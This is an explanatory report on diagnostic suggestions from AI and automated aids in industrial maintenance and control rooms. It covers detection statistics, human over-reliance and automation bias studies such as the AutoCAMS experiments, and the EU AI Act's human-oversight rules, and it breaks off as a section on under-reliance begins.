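# AI diagnostic suggestions for industrial technicians and control-room operators: over-reliance, override and who analyses first

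## How diagnostic suggestions reach technicians and operators

A diagnostic aid is software that takes measurements from a machine or an industrial plant and reports which fault is present or likely. This report, the diagnostic suggestion, goes to a person who decides what to do about it, such as a maintenance technician next to a pump or an operator who runs a refinery, power grid or water network from a control room. Some aids apply rules that engineers wrote, such as reporting cavitation when suction pressure drops and vibration climbs. Others compare readings with statistics from past failures, and newer ones use machine learning, including language models supplied with manuals and old repair notes.

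A technician or operator can err by acting on a false suggestion or by dismissing a true one. How often either happens depends partly on the person and partly on how rare the fault is, how much of the evidence comes with the suggestion, whether anyone can check the diagnosis, and how much time they have. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, have terms for all this, but the terms are easy to mix up.

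### One fault, from sensor reading to work order

Take an invented cooling-water pump with a bearing that has begun to fail. Inside the bearing, balls roll between an inner ring, which turns with the shaft, and an outer ring, which stays still. A pit in the outer ring produces a small knock each time a ball rolls over it. An accelerometer on the pump housing picks up the knocks along with everything else that shakes, and software splits the signal into its frequencies. For a pit in the outer ring, the knocks should come at a frequency of

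f = (n / 2) × s × (1 − (d / D) × cos φ)

where n is the number of balls, s the shaft speed in revolutions per second, d the diameter of a ball, D the diameter of the circle on which the ball centres travel, and φ the angle at which the balls press on the rings. Nine balls, 25 revolutions per second, a ball one-fifth as wide as the circle and an angle of zero give 90 knocks per second. A peak at 90 hertz is therefore evidence for this particular damage.

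The monitoring system compares the peak with a limit set by an engineer. When the peak exceeds the limit, the system writes a fault code, a short label such as "vibration high, pump 14" that records the out-of-range reading but not its cause. Another rule filters the codes so that only a condition lasting ten minutes at full speed becomes an alert on someone's screen. The diagnostic aid then combines the peak with temperature, load and repair history to produce a diagnosis, such as "outer-ring bearing damage, 80% likely". Many products also recommend an action, such as "replace bearing within two weeks", and enter it in a draft work order.

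Each of these steps drops information. A technician or operator who receives only the recommendation cannot tell whether the reading barely crossed the limit, or whether somebody moved the accelerometer the week before.

The most obvious human decision is the maintenance planner's choice to approve the draft or send it back. Maldeniya (2026), in *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems*, advises manufacturers to start with such drafts and to keep the evidence, unresolved constraints and approval status visible until someone releases the work. (These systems hold a plant's maintenance, equipment and business records.) The article also separates technical suitability from operational feasibility. A planner may agree that the bearing is failing and still reject the order because the store has no spare or the plant needs the pump until the weekend. In a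 log, this rejection looks the same as one by a planner who thinks the diagnosis is wrong, so raw counts of overrides are hard to interpret.

At the pump, the technician decides again, this time whether to replace the bearing immediately or test first. What they find inside is often the only proof of whether the diagnosis was right, and Maldeniya recommends tracking such findings against a baseline. The engineer who set the vibration limit, perhaps years earlier, also decided which faults would come to anyone's attention, though nobody at the pump sees that decision.

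### The technician and the control-room operator

A technician who doubts the diagnosis usually has days to check it. They can hold a portable vibration meter to the housing, look for metal in the grease, or stop the pump and take the bearing out. These checks all take working time, and stopping the pump also interrupts production, but they provide evidence that the aid did not have. Removing the bearing shows conclusively whether the diagnosis was right.

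A control-room operator can rarely inspect the equipment directly. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives a typical case in its examples for the EU's AI Act: a system detects anomalies in a power grid, predicts an outage and warns the control centre, where the operator can switch loads to prevent it. They can call up trends, compare neighbouring measurements or phone a field crew, but the process keeps moving, and the operator may have a few minutes to act.

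The operator's displays often use the same sensors as the aid. If a drifting sensor caused a wrong diagnosis, an operator who checks the trend on the screen will see the same drift, which seems to confirm the diagnosis. When an operator responds to a warning by switching loads and no outage follows, nobody learns whether there would have been one otherwise. Technicians get feedback on the suggestions they follow, at least when they open the machine, but operators may get very little. Findings about how technicians learn to use an aid therefore can't be assumed to apply to control rooms.

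### Stages and degree of automation

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages by the part of the work it takes over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. On the pump, the accelerometer and its filters acquire information. Software analyses the information and names the bearing damage. Drafting the work order counts as selecting an action, and a relay that shuts the pump down without human approval carries one out.

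Designers can automate each stage more or less fully. An aid that names a single fault does more of the analysis than one that ranks five possible faults, and a system that picks a repair and goes ahead unless somebody objects does more of the selecting than one that lists three repairs. The "degree of automation" rises when a system takes over more of a stage or moves on to a later stage. This gives only a rough ordering, so it is hard to say whether a plant that automates all of the analysis and none of the selection has a higher degree than one that automates half of each.

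The ordering matters because, in 18 experiments that Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled in 2014, a higher degree of automation tended to improve routine performance but worsen performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

Diagnostic suggestions are close to the boundary between analysis and choosing an action, and products combine the two. "Outer-ring damage" is analysis, while "Replace the bearing" also includes a choice of action. A technician who accepts the second suggestion may have thought about only the diagnosis or only the action. The two can also differ in quality. For example, the bearing may be damaged, but the sensible response may be to grease it and wait for the planned shutdown.

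### Hit rate, false alarm rate, base rate and AUC

If the plant's owner has 1,000 such pumps and 20 of them have a failing bearing, the base rate (the share of cases in which the fault is present) is 2%. The aid assesses each pump once. It raises an alert for 18 of the 20 faulty pumps, so its hit rate (the share of faulty cases it catches) is 90%. It also raises an alert for 49 of the 980 healthy pumps, so its false alarm rate (the share of healthy cases that produce an alert) is 5%.

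These are respectable figures, yet the maintenance crew will have a poor opinion of the aid. They receive 67 alerts, of which 18 are real. Nearly three out of four visits find a healthy bearing. With h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b)) = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049) ≈ 27%

If 200 of the 1,000 pumps were failing, the same aid with the same hit rate and false alarm rate would produce 180 correct alerts and 40 false ones, so 82% of its alerts would be correct. The difference comes entirely from the base rate. People sometimes say "false alarm rate" when they mean the share of alerts that are false. In the original example, that share is 73%, while the actual false alarm rate is 5%. A vendor and a crew can therefore quote very different numbers for the same system and both be correct.

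Most aids compute a score for each case and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but produces more false alarms. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half.

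Among five of the pumps, the two faulty ones score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three healthy ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each faulty pump with each healthy one gives six pairs. The faulty pump scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The calculation doesn't use the base rate or the plant's chosen threshold, so most of a crew's visits can be to healthy pumps even when the AUC is high.

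### Following and rejecting suggestions

Hit rates and false alarm rates describe only the aid, so researchers studying how people use it classify each case by whether the suggestion was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Person follows the suggestion | Person rejects the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | Over-reliance (a commission error) | Appropriate reliance (a justified override) |

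The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that people followed, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right suggestions that they rejected. Reliance is appropriate to the extent that both rates are low.

A single accuracy figure hides this. Of the 67 alerts in the pump example, 49 are wrong, so a crew that ignores them all is right 73% of the time but leaves 18 failing bearings running. Acting on every alert eliminates under-reliance but maximizes over-reliance. Whether that is a bad policy depends on what "acting" means. If it means a ten-minute inspection, saving 18 pumps is worth 49 unnecessary visits. If it means replacing the bearing, the crew discards 49 good ones. A study of reliance is therefore hard to use unless it says which action counted as following an alert.

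The table's categories also depend on hindsight. A technician may have good reasons to reject a suggestion, given the information available at the time, and still be counted as under-relying if the suggestion proves correct. Outside the laboratory, people often don't know whether a suggestion was correct, because technicians don't usually open a machine after dismissing an alert unless the machine later breaks.

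The aid raised no alert for 933 pumps, and people readily treat the absence of an alert as a suggestion that a pump is fine. Two of them were not. If the crew misses those two because no alert appeared, it commits omission errors, which a study of alerts alone will not record.

### Automation bias, complacency and trust

Over-reliance is a count of outcomes, regardless of how the person arrived at them. A technician can follow a wrong diagnosis even after an hour of careful testing because the fault is deceptive. Automation bias is a way of deciding in which the person uses the system's output instead of searching for information and weighing it themselves. It can lead to commission errors when the output is wrong and omission errors when the system gives no output.

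Complacency means checking an aid's diagnoses less often than its reliability warrants. An operator who verifies one diagnosis in fifty may be sensible if the aid errs once in ten thousand cases, but is complacent if it errs once in ten. A complacent operator can go months without a mistake if the aid happens to be right, so error counts will not reveal the problem. Researchers have to observe the checking itself. In experiments with simulated process plants, for example, they log which readings a participant opens before accepting a diagnosis.

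Trust is an attitude, and researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. It influences behaviour but does not determine it. An operator who distrusts an aid may follow it anyway when several alarms sound at once and there is no time to investigate. A technician who trusts one completely may still open the pump because the procedure requires it. A survey showing that staff trust a new system is therefore weak evidence about whether they over-rely on it.

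### What "human in the loop" demands, and what the law requires

Formally, a human in the loop is someone who must accept, change or reject the system's output before it takes effect. A planner who must release a draft work order before anything happens to the pump is in the loop, but an operator who can watch and cancel an automatic shutdown is not, because the shutdown doesn't need the operator's approval. The definition sets no standard for the quality of the review, so a planner who approves forty drafts in two minutes meets it as well as one who studies the spectrum each time.

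*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as it stood in the European Commission's online copy on 27 July 2026, sets human oversight requirements for systems that the Act classes as "high-risk". Providers must supply such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Article calls automation bias. On this point it singles out systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, as diagnostic aids do.

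Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output, so a system that acts by itself under supervision could comply. The exception is remote biometric identification, for which two competent people must, in most uses, separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, oversight must be commensurate with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

The AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that this focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and the context of use, which contribute to the bias too. It also doubts that authorities can easily enforce a duty of awareness. In the pump example, the provider can print a warning in the manual, but the plant decides how many drafts a planner has to clear in an hour.

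Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the article's wording but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A plant that installs an aid in 2027 could therefore run it for years without Article 14 ever applying.

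The European Union moved its machinery regulation to the part of the AI Act's Annex I where most of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Many diagnostic aids will probably fall outside the high-risk category. In critical infrastructure, a system counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component", meaning that its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or that its failure would endanger them. The amended Act excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. The Commission's draft guidelines on the classification, published on 19 May 2026, clarify existing obligations and, as the lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) point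 out, create no new ones. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so keeping a human involved does not take it out of the category.

The European Commission treats an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as a high-risk safety component. It does not class a predictive-maintenance tool for gas pipelines as high-risk, because the tool has no direct control over safety functions and separate safety systems work without it. It also does not class the outage warning to the grid control centre as high-risk, because the warning is one precaution among several and a wrong one would not cause an outage.

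That last argument treats the aid as harmless because a person stands between it and the grid, which depends on the person behaving the same way once the aid is there. But an operator could switch loads on a false warning and so change the state of a live grid, or could stop scanning the trends because the aid usually gives notice, and then miss an incident that it fails to flag. Whether operators really do this is an empirical question, but the classification is based on the assumption that they don't.

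A lighter duty also applies to ordinary diagnostic aids. Under the amended Article 4, everyone who provides or deploys an AI system must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it, taking account of their training and the context of use, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would spell out how to comply with the high-risk rules. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and the rest remain in development.

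Official guidance on operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical processes, is voluntary and comes mainly from cybersecurity agencies. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its Australian counterpart, with partner agencies from several other countries, published joint principles for bringing AI into these systems. The agencies ask operators of critical infrastructure to train staff in the risks of AI, consider whether each use justifies those risks, and test models continuously under clear governance. They also ask operators to keep humans overseeing the AI, make sure it can fail safely, and include it in their incident response plans.

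## Over-reliance: following a wrong diagnosis

Researchers can't easily measure how often people in a working plant follow a wrong diagnosis, because a good aid is seldom wrong and nobody knows beforehand which of its diagnoses will be. Instead, they simulate a plant, give people an aid that is right many times in a row, and then make it wrong once. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology produced an unusually detailed series of results this way, using engineering students and a simulation called AutoCAMS.

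### A simulated plant and an aid that fails once

AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. Its five subsystems normally keep oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within a target range without help. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a version in which nine malfunctions could occur in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, including blocked valves, leaking valves and defective sensors. When a fault occurs, a master alarm lights up, and the participant has to identify the cause and choose the matching repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant has to control the subsystem by hand. If the order is wrong, the alarm stays red and the participant has to continue the manual control.

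Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs appear only after a mouse click and vanish ten seconds later. The software logs each click, and the experimenters worked out beforehand which readings were necessary to verify each diagnosis. The simplest faults take two readings to confirm, and those of medium difficulty take three or four. The hardest take two readings and two trial interventions in the system, because the readings alone fit two different causes. As side tasks, participants also recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked on an icon whenever it appeared.

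The experiment had 56 students in four groups of 14. One group worked entirely by hand. The second had an aid that named the fault (information analysis support). The third had an aid that also listed the actions to take (action selection), and the fourth had one that carried out these actions as soon as the student confirmed them (action implementation). The paper abbreviates action implementation support as "AI support", where "AI" does not mean artificial intelligence. The experimenters decided in advance when the aid would be right or wrong.

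On the first day the students spent four and a half hours learning the system and diagnosing its faults without any aid, and all passed a test at the end. On the second day they worked through five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups had their aid in the middle three. The experimenters told these groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

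The aids helped the students while their diagnoses were correct. In the first block, the groups diagnosed between 81% and 87% of faults correctly. This rose to about 100% over three blocks with an aid, while the manual group averaged 91% over the same blocks. The aided students were also faster. Those with the most automated aid sent the right repair order after 21 seconds on average, against 28 seconds for the other two aided groups. All three aids supplied the same diagnoses, so the students with the most automated aid apparently just accepted them sooner.

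After 18 correct diagnoses, an extra fault occurred at the end of the fourth block and the aid misdiagnosed it.

| Group of 14 students | What the aid did | Students who got the extra fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | No aid | 1 (7%) |
| Information analysis | Named the fault | 6 (43%) |
| Action selection | Named the fault and listed the actions | 7 (50%) |
| Action implementation | Named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out on confirmation | 5 (36%) |

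Of the 42 aided students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, although 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. The aid led many students away from an answer they could probably have found themselves.

This doesn't mean that the aid did harm overall. Over the 19 faults in those three blocks, an aided student got about 18.6 right on average and an unaided one about 17.3. If w is the share of the aid's diagnoses that are wrong, and students always follow right diagnoses but catch only 57% of wrong ones, their accuracy is

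(1 − w) × 100% + w × 57%

This stays above the manual group's 91% until w reaches about 21%. On these figures, an aid that misdiagnosed one fault in six would still be better than none. But the calculation assumes that people keep behaving as they did at the first failure, and that all faults cost the same. A plant's aid may well fail on unusual faults, where a wrong repair could be especially expensive.

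### Checking everything and still following the aid

Of the 18 students who erred, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong but still sent the wrong repair order. The other seven had skipped the checking.

The students checked fairly diligently. Over the three aided blocks they gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, but they continued to open about 93% of the necessary ones (98% for the simplest faults and 91% for the hardest). On the hardest faults, students with the most automated aid checked less than the others, mainly because they left out the trial interventions. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who followed it.

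The students who caught the error did differ from those who followed the aid in how long they spent on each reading. While the aid was right, both groups spent equally long. On the misdiagnosed fault, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, as one would expect of someone who has just seen a number that doesn't fit, while the others kept their usual pace.

The click log cannot show why these students followed the wrong diagnosis after opening readings that contradicted it. They may have noticed the contradiction and decided that the aid was more likely to be right, or they may have opened the readings out of habit without taking them in. The group ran a second experiment, with 88 engineering students, to distinguish these explanations. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) first reported it in *Misuse of automation*, and the 2012 paper reanalyses it at greater length. All 88 students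 used the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how these readings related to each other. They then compared the answers with the log.

Eleven of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". The remaining student had opened them all and could describe how they contradicted the diagnosis, but he followed it anyway and couldn't give a clear reason.

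The middle category is the new finding, and it depends on four people. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which is what they would have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been correct, when it was much lower. Inattention could explain this, but the students may instead have looked at the number and read it, or remembered it, as the diagnosis led them to expect. Manzey and colleagues had considered this kind of confirmation bias unlikely in their first experiment, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. The questionnaire can't distinguish between the two explanations, since the students answered it after making their decision. Ordinary forgetting is a weaker explanation. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked, although a reading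 that exposes an error is also easier to remember.

For plants, the difference between incomplete and inattentive checking matters more than the exact counts. Requiring operators to open three trends before confirming a diagnosis addresses incomplete checking. It does little for someone who opens all three without taking them in, and that person will still appear compliant in the audit log. Having people write down the readings, or record their own diagnosis before they see the aid's, would address inattentive checking more directly.

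### Degree of automation and the return to manual work

In the first experiment, the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not depend reliably on how much the aid did for them. The group with the most automated aid had the fewest students who followed it. With 14 people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and other experiments found one. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots in a simulator had to deal with ice on the wings or the tailplane. Pilots performed worse with wrong information from an aid than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even when it contradicted what they could feel in the aircraft's movement. The effect was stronger when the aid recommended a response as well as naming the kind of icing.

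Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the four-stage scheme of automation, compares this pattern to felling trees, where a taller tree falls harder. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), a talk for NASA, he illustrates it with a simulated robot arm. Some participants steered the arm by hand with the help of a guidance line on the screen, and others used an autopilot that followed the line. For six runs the line was correct, and the autopilot gave the best results. On the seventh run the line led towards a table, and the autopilot group did worst.

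The robot arm's autopilot moved the arm along the wrong line unless somebody intervened. All three AutoCAMS aids instead waited for the student to accept the diagnosis, so the student made the critical mistake at the same point with each aid. That may be why the degree of automation made so little difference in AutoCAMS.

People might even be more careful with an aid that acts unless they veto it than with one that waits for their confirmation. In a 2002 experiment with essentially the same task, Bernd Lorenz and colleagues used an aid that acted after a fixed interval unless the operator objected. People who worked with this aid spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than people with a less automated one. But as Manzey and colleagues point out, the operators could not speed things up by confirming early, so they may have checked more simply because they had to wait anyway.

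The degree of automation had a clearer effect once the aid was gone. Manzey and colleagues compared the first block with the fifth and last, in which all the students returned to manual work. The aided students diagnosed faults as accurately as before and somewhat faster, so three blocks with an aid had not damaged their diagnostic skill. Students who had carried out the actions themselves also got better at keeping the oxygen level in range during a fault, but those whose aid had carried out the actions got slightly worse.

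This difference was only just statistically significant, and only after the experimenters combined the two less automated groups. It is also what one would expect if people improve at what they practise. But participants used the aid for only two hours, and Manzey and colleagues warn that their result may underestimate the loss of skill in real jobs, where it can develop over months and years.

The Berlin group also tested tired people and found, contrary to its expectations, that they followed a wrong diagnosis less often. Thirty-two engineering students worked with an aid in two sessions, one during the day and one between 4 and 8 in the morning after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis in the second session, which was at night for half of them. Of the 16 students who received it by day, 7 followed it, compared with 1 of the 16 who received it at night. The sleepy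 students also checked more of the necessary readings (97% against 92%) and took longer over it. They seem to have known that they were impaired and compensated for it.

The students' extra care at night came with slower responses to a side task, and those with the more automated aid had more trouble when they had to return to manual work. One sleepless night in a laboratory is also very different from a month of night shifts, so the experiment doesn't establish that tired operators are safe from automation bias. But the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis by day and the 16 who received it at night had the same training and the same kinds of aid, so the experiment suggests that the risk of following a wrong diagnosis depends heavily on how much effort people put into checking.

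### Training people on the aid's mistakes

All the students in these experiments had heard that the aid could fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing a failure does more than hearing about one. They trained 24 engineering students on ten faults with an aid. For half of the students, the aid gave no alarm on two of the faults, and the experimenters made sure the students found out. For the other half, the aid caught all ten. All the students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

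Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked the first missed fault until the system had reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The gap is wide, but each group had only about ten people, so 18% means two students. By the second missed fault, the gap had closed, with 22% and 18% overlooking it, apparently because the first group had learned from a single miss during the test.

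The training also changed how closely students watched the plant when no alarm was showing. In the two minutes before a fault, students who had experienced misses opened 19 readings a minute, while the others opened 14.

This vigilance did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Incomplete checking explained most of these errors, since about 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped something they needed. Those who followed it had also been less thorough on the first nine faults, opening 49% of the relevant readings on average, against 89% for the students who later caught the error.

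In a 2006 experiment summarised by Bahner and colleagues, students encountered wrong diagnoses in training instead of missed faults. They then checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but watched the plant no more closely while no alarm was showing, the reverse of the effect of training with missed faults. People apparently judge an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately, even when both come from the same device. This is reasonable, since one function can be reliable while the other isn't, but it means that a course on missed alarms will not prepare trainees for a wrong diagnosis.

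The 88-student experiment gives the best evidence that exposure to wrong diagnoses reduces commission errors as well as increasing checking. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis on their first fault. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The difference is statistically significant, but it would not have been if the counts had been 3 and 8.

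Reichenbach and colleagues also asked students repeatedly how much they trusted the aid, and compared the answers with how thoroughly those who worked the full two hours checked its diagnoses. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But students who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings throughout, even after their trust had largely returned, while the others opened 92%. A plant that used a trust survey to decide when to retrain staff would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion.

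Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The researchers had assumed that a long run of correct diagnoses would make people careless. The numbers are too small to show that longer experience helps, but they don't support the idea that complacency builds up steadily, at least within two hours. Many of these students seem to have relied on the aid from the start.

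It is less certain whether the benefit of training lasts. In a separate experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process plant and returned a week later for a three-hour test. Some had trained with an aid that missed faults, some with one that misdiagnosed them and some with a perfect one. Those whose aid had missed faults were very prone to follow a misdiagnosis in the test, which agrees with the Berlin results. By the end of the test, the groups no longer differed in trust.

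A plant could apply this fairly cheaply by including a few wrong diagnoses in simulator sessions or by replaying old cases in which the aid was wrong. The examples should cover everything the aid does, including its alarms, diagnoses and recommended actions. A course should presumably limit the number of failures, since people who see an aid fail too often may start to ignore it when it is right.

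### A missing diagnosis and a wrong one

An aid can also fail by giving no diagnosis. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared this with a wrong diagnosis. Participants ran a simulated environmental control process with an aid that was right for several trials. Then the aid disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another. A control group never had an aid. Both failures came as a surprise, whereas earlier comparisons had been hard to interpret because participants had more reason to expect one kind of failure than the other.

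While the aid was correct, it made diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Both kinds of failure undid some of these gains. People who lost the aid took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

This is probably because a missing diagnosis is easy to notice. Someone who sees an empty panel knows they have to diagnose the fault themselves, and the main harm is the extra time this takes. A wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one, so nothing prompts them to start from scratch. The last block of the first AutoCAMS experiment fits this account, since students who knew they no longer had an aid diagnosed faults as accurately as before. But losing an aid without notice can still harm performance. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, another experiment with a simulated process,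 the first unexpected loss of an aid significantly impaired both the diagnosis and the handling of the fault.

Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when its confidence is low. A designer could go further and have the aid withhold a diagnosis when its confidence falls below a set level, which would turn some wrong diagnoses into missing ones. Both measures work only if the aid is less confident when it is wrong. If a drifting sensor produces a clean, familiar pattern, the aid may be as confident as usual, and then neither measure will help.

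### Warning people that the aid can be wrong

A warning costs much less than simulator training, and the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach by requiring providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The Berlin experimenters warned all the students who had the diagnostic aid, but 18 of the 42 in the first experiment still followed the wrong diagnosis. The warning wasn't enough to prevent over-reliance, but it may have reduced it; the experiment can't show this because every aided student was warned.

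Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, did include people who received no warning. Their three experiments, with 175, 198 and 243 participants, used a medical setting rather than an industrial one. Participants classified images of tissue samples for an invented disease, according to whether dark or light cells predominated. For the first 60 samples, most participants received suggestions from a fictitious AI that systematically made one kind of mistake. For some, the AI reported disease where there was none, and for others it missed disease that was present. Participants then classified another 25 samples without help, to test whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

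In the first experiment, one group learned that the AI was wrong in 20% of cases, another that it was right in 80%, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. The first group was less inclined to follow wrong suggestions, and less likely to adopt the AI's bias, than the second. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias in AI, with no figures, also reduced the adoption of bias. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI from the start. Participants who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than this group.

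Earlier evidence on wording is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Kim and Song in which participants were less willing to accept an AI's recommendations once they knew how well it performed, whether they saw an error rate or an accuracy rate. Still, a vendor can write "wrong in one case out of five" instead of "80% accurate" at no extra cost, and on this evidence the change is more likely to help than to harm.

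People's tendency to adopt an AI's bias deserves more attention in industry than it gets. In a 2023 experiment, Vicente and Matute found that people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after they stopped working with it, although they could do the task well without help. A technician who has spent a year with an aid that mistakes loose mountings for bearing damage might similarly start making that mistake on machines that have no aid. Switching off a faulty aid may therefore not immediately restore people's earlier judgement. This is an extrapolation from people who looked at coloured cells for an hour or less, not a finding about technicians.

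### Students, pilots and licensed operators

These findings may not carry over to industry. The AutoCAMS participants were students who had known the system for a day or two, and nothing bad happened if they ordered the wrong repair. An experienced operator knows much better how the plant behaves and is accountable for the result. Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students more or less similar to the people who use such systems, but acknowledge that a few hours in a laboratory cannot reproduce effects that take months or years to develop.

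The share of students who followed the first wrong diagnosis also varied widely, from 20% to 75% across the AutoCAMS experiments up to 2010, although these used much the same task and the same type of participant. Students in the 88-person experiment, where the rate was low, had practised longer than those in the 56-person one and had to pass a 45-minute practical test to take part, which may explain some of the difference. There is no reason to expect a particular percentage from the laboratory to hold in a refinery.

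Professionals in other fields have followed wrong suggestions, as Sarter and Schroeder's pilots did. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which automated readings of heart traces wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of these cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. These were real patients, so artificial laboratory conditions cannot explain the error. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments up to that time and found that experts as well as novices became complacent, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and that simple practice did not remove the complacency.

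Wickens describes an experiment closer to a control room. Its 48 participants, all with experience of air traffic control, used an aid that recommended how to keep two aircraft apart. The aid was right for several blocks, then recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one of the aircraft into conflict with a third. Participants resolved markedly fewer conflicts at this first failure than when the aid was right. The drop was much smaller for the half who had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. The standard radar picture shows traffic from above, so participants without the extra display had very little to check vertical manoeuvres against.

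Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have challenged the laboratory work most directly. In an experiment published in *Human Factors* in 2020, they tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator with different degrees of automation. They did not find the trade-offs that the lumberjack account predicts, and they questioned whether results from simple tasks carry over to complex work. Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey replied in the same journal. They accepted that the degree of automation had shown no effect but denied that the experiment properly tested their claim.

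The reply is somewhat persuasive. The lumberjack claim is mainly about what happens when automation fails, particularly the first time, so a test of it has to compare routine work with such a failure at each degree of automation. But Jamieson and Skraaning still have a point. If an effect appears reliably among students doing a simplified task but is hard to find among licensed operators, plant designers have good reason to ask for evidence from operators before basing decisions on it.

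This dispute, about whether more automation makes failures worse, has limited bearing on over-reliance on a wrong diagnosis. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, students followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often whichever aid they had, so that finding could stand even if Jamieson and Skraaning were entirely right.

The student results could either overstate or understate how often operators would follow a wrong diagnosis. Operators know their plant, often work in crews and have procedures that require them to confirm a diagnosis, all of which should help them catch errors. But an operator may see hundreds of correct diagnoses before a wrong one, whereas the students saw twenty at most. The students could also get readings that proved the aid wrong with a few clicks, while a technician may have to dismantle a pump to get equally conclusive evidence.

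A plant with a training simulator could measure over-reliance in its own crews. It could give them a wrong diagnosis without warning, late in an ordinary session, and record which readings they open, what they do and what they can report afterwards. The Berlin method requires little more than that. A crew that follows the wrong diagnosis will also have had the kind of experience that made the students more careful.

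## Under-reliance: ignoring a correct warning

The aid in the AutoCAMS experiments was almost always right, but plant staff often get dozens of false alarms before a real one. They may then respond to the real one late or not at all.

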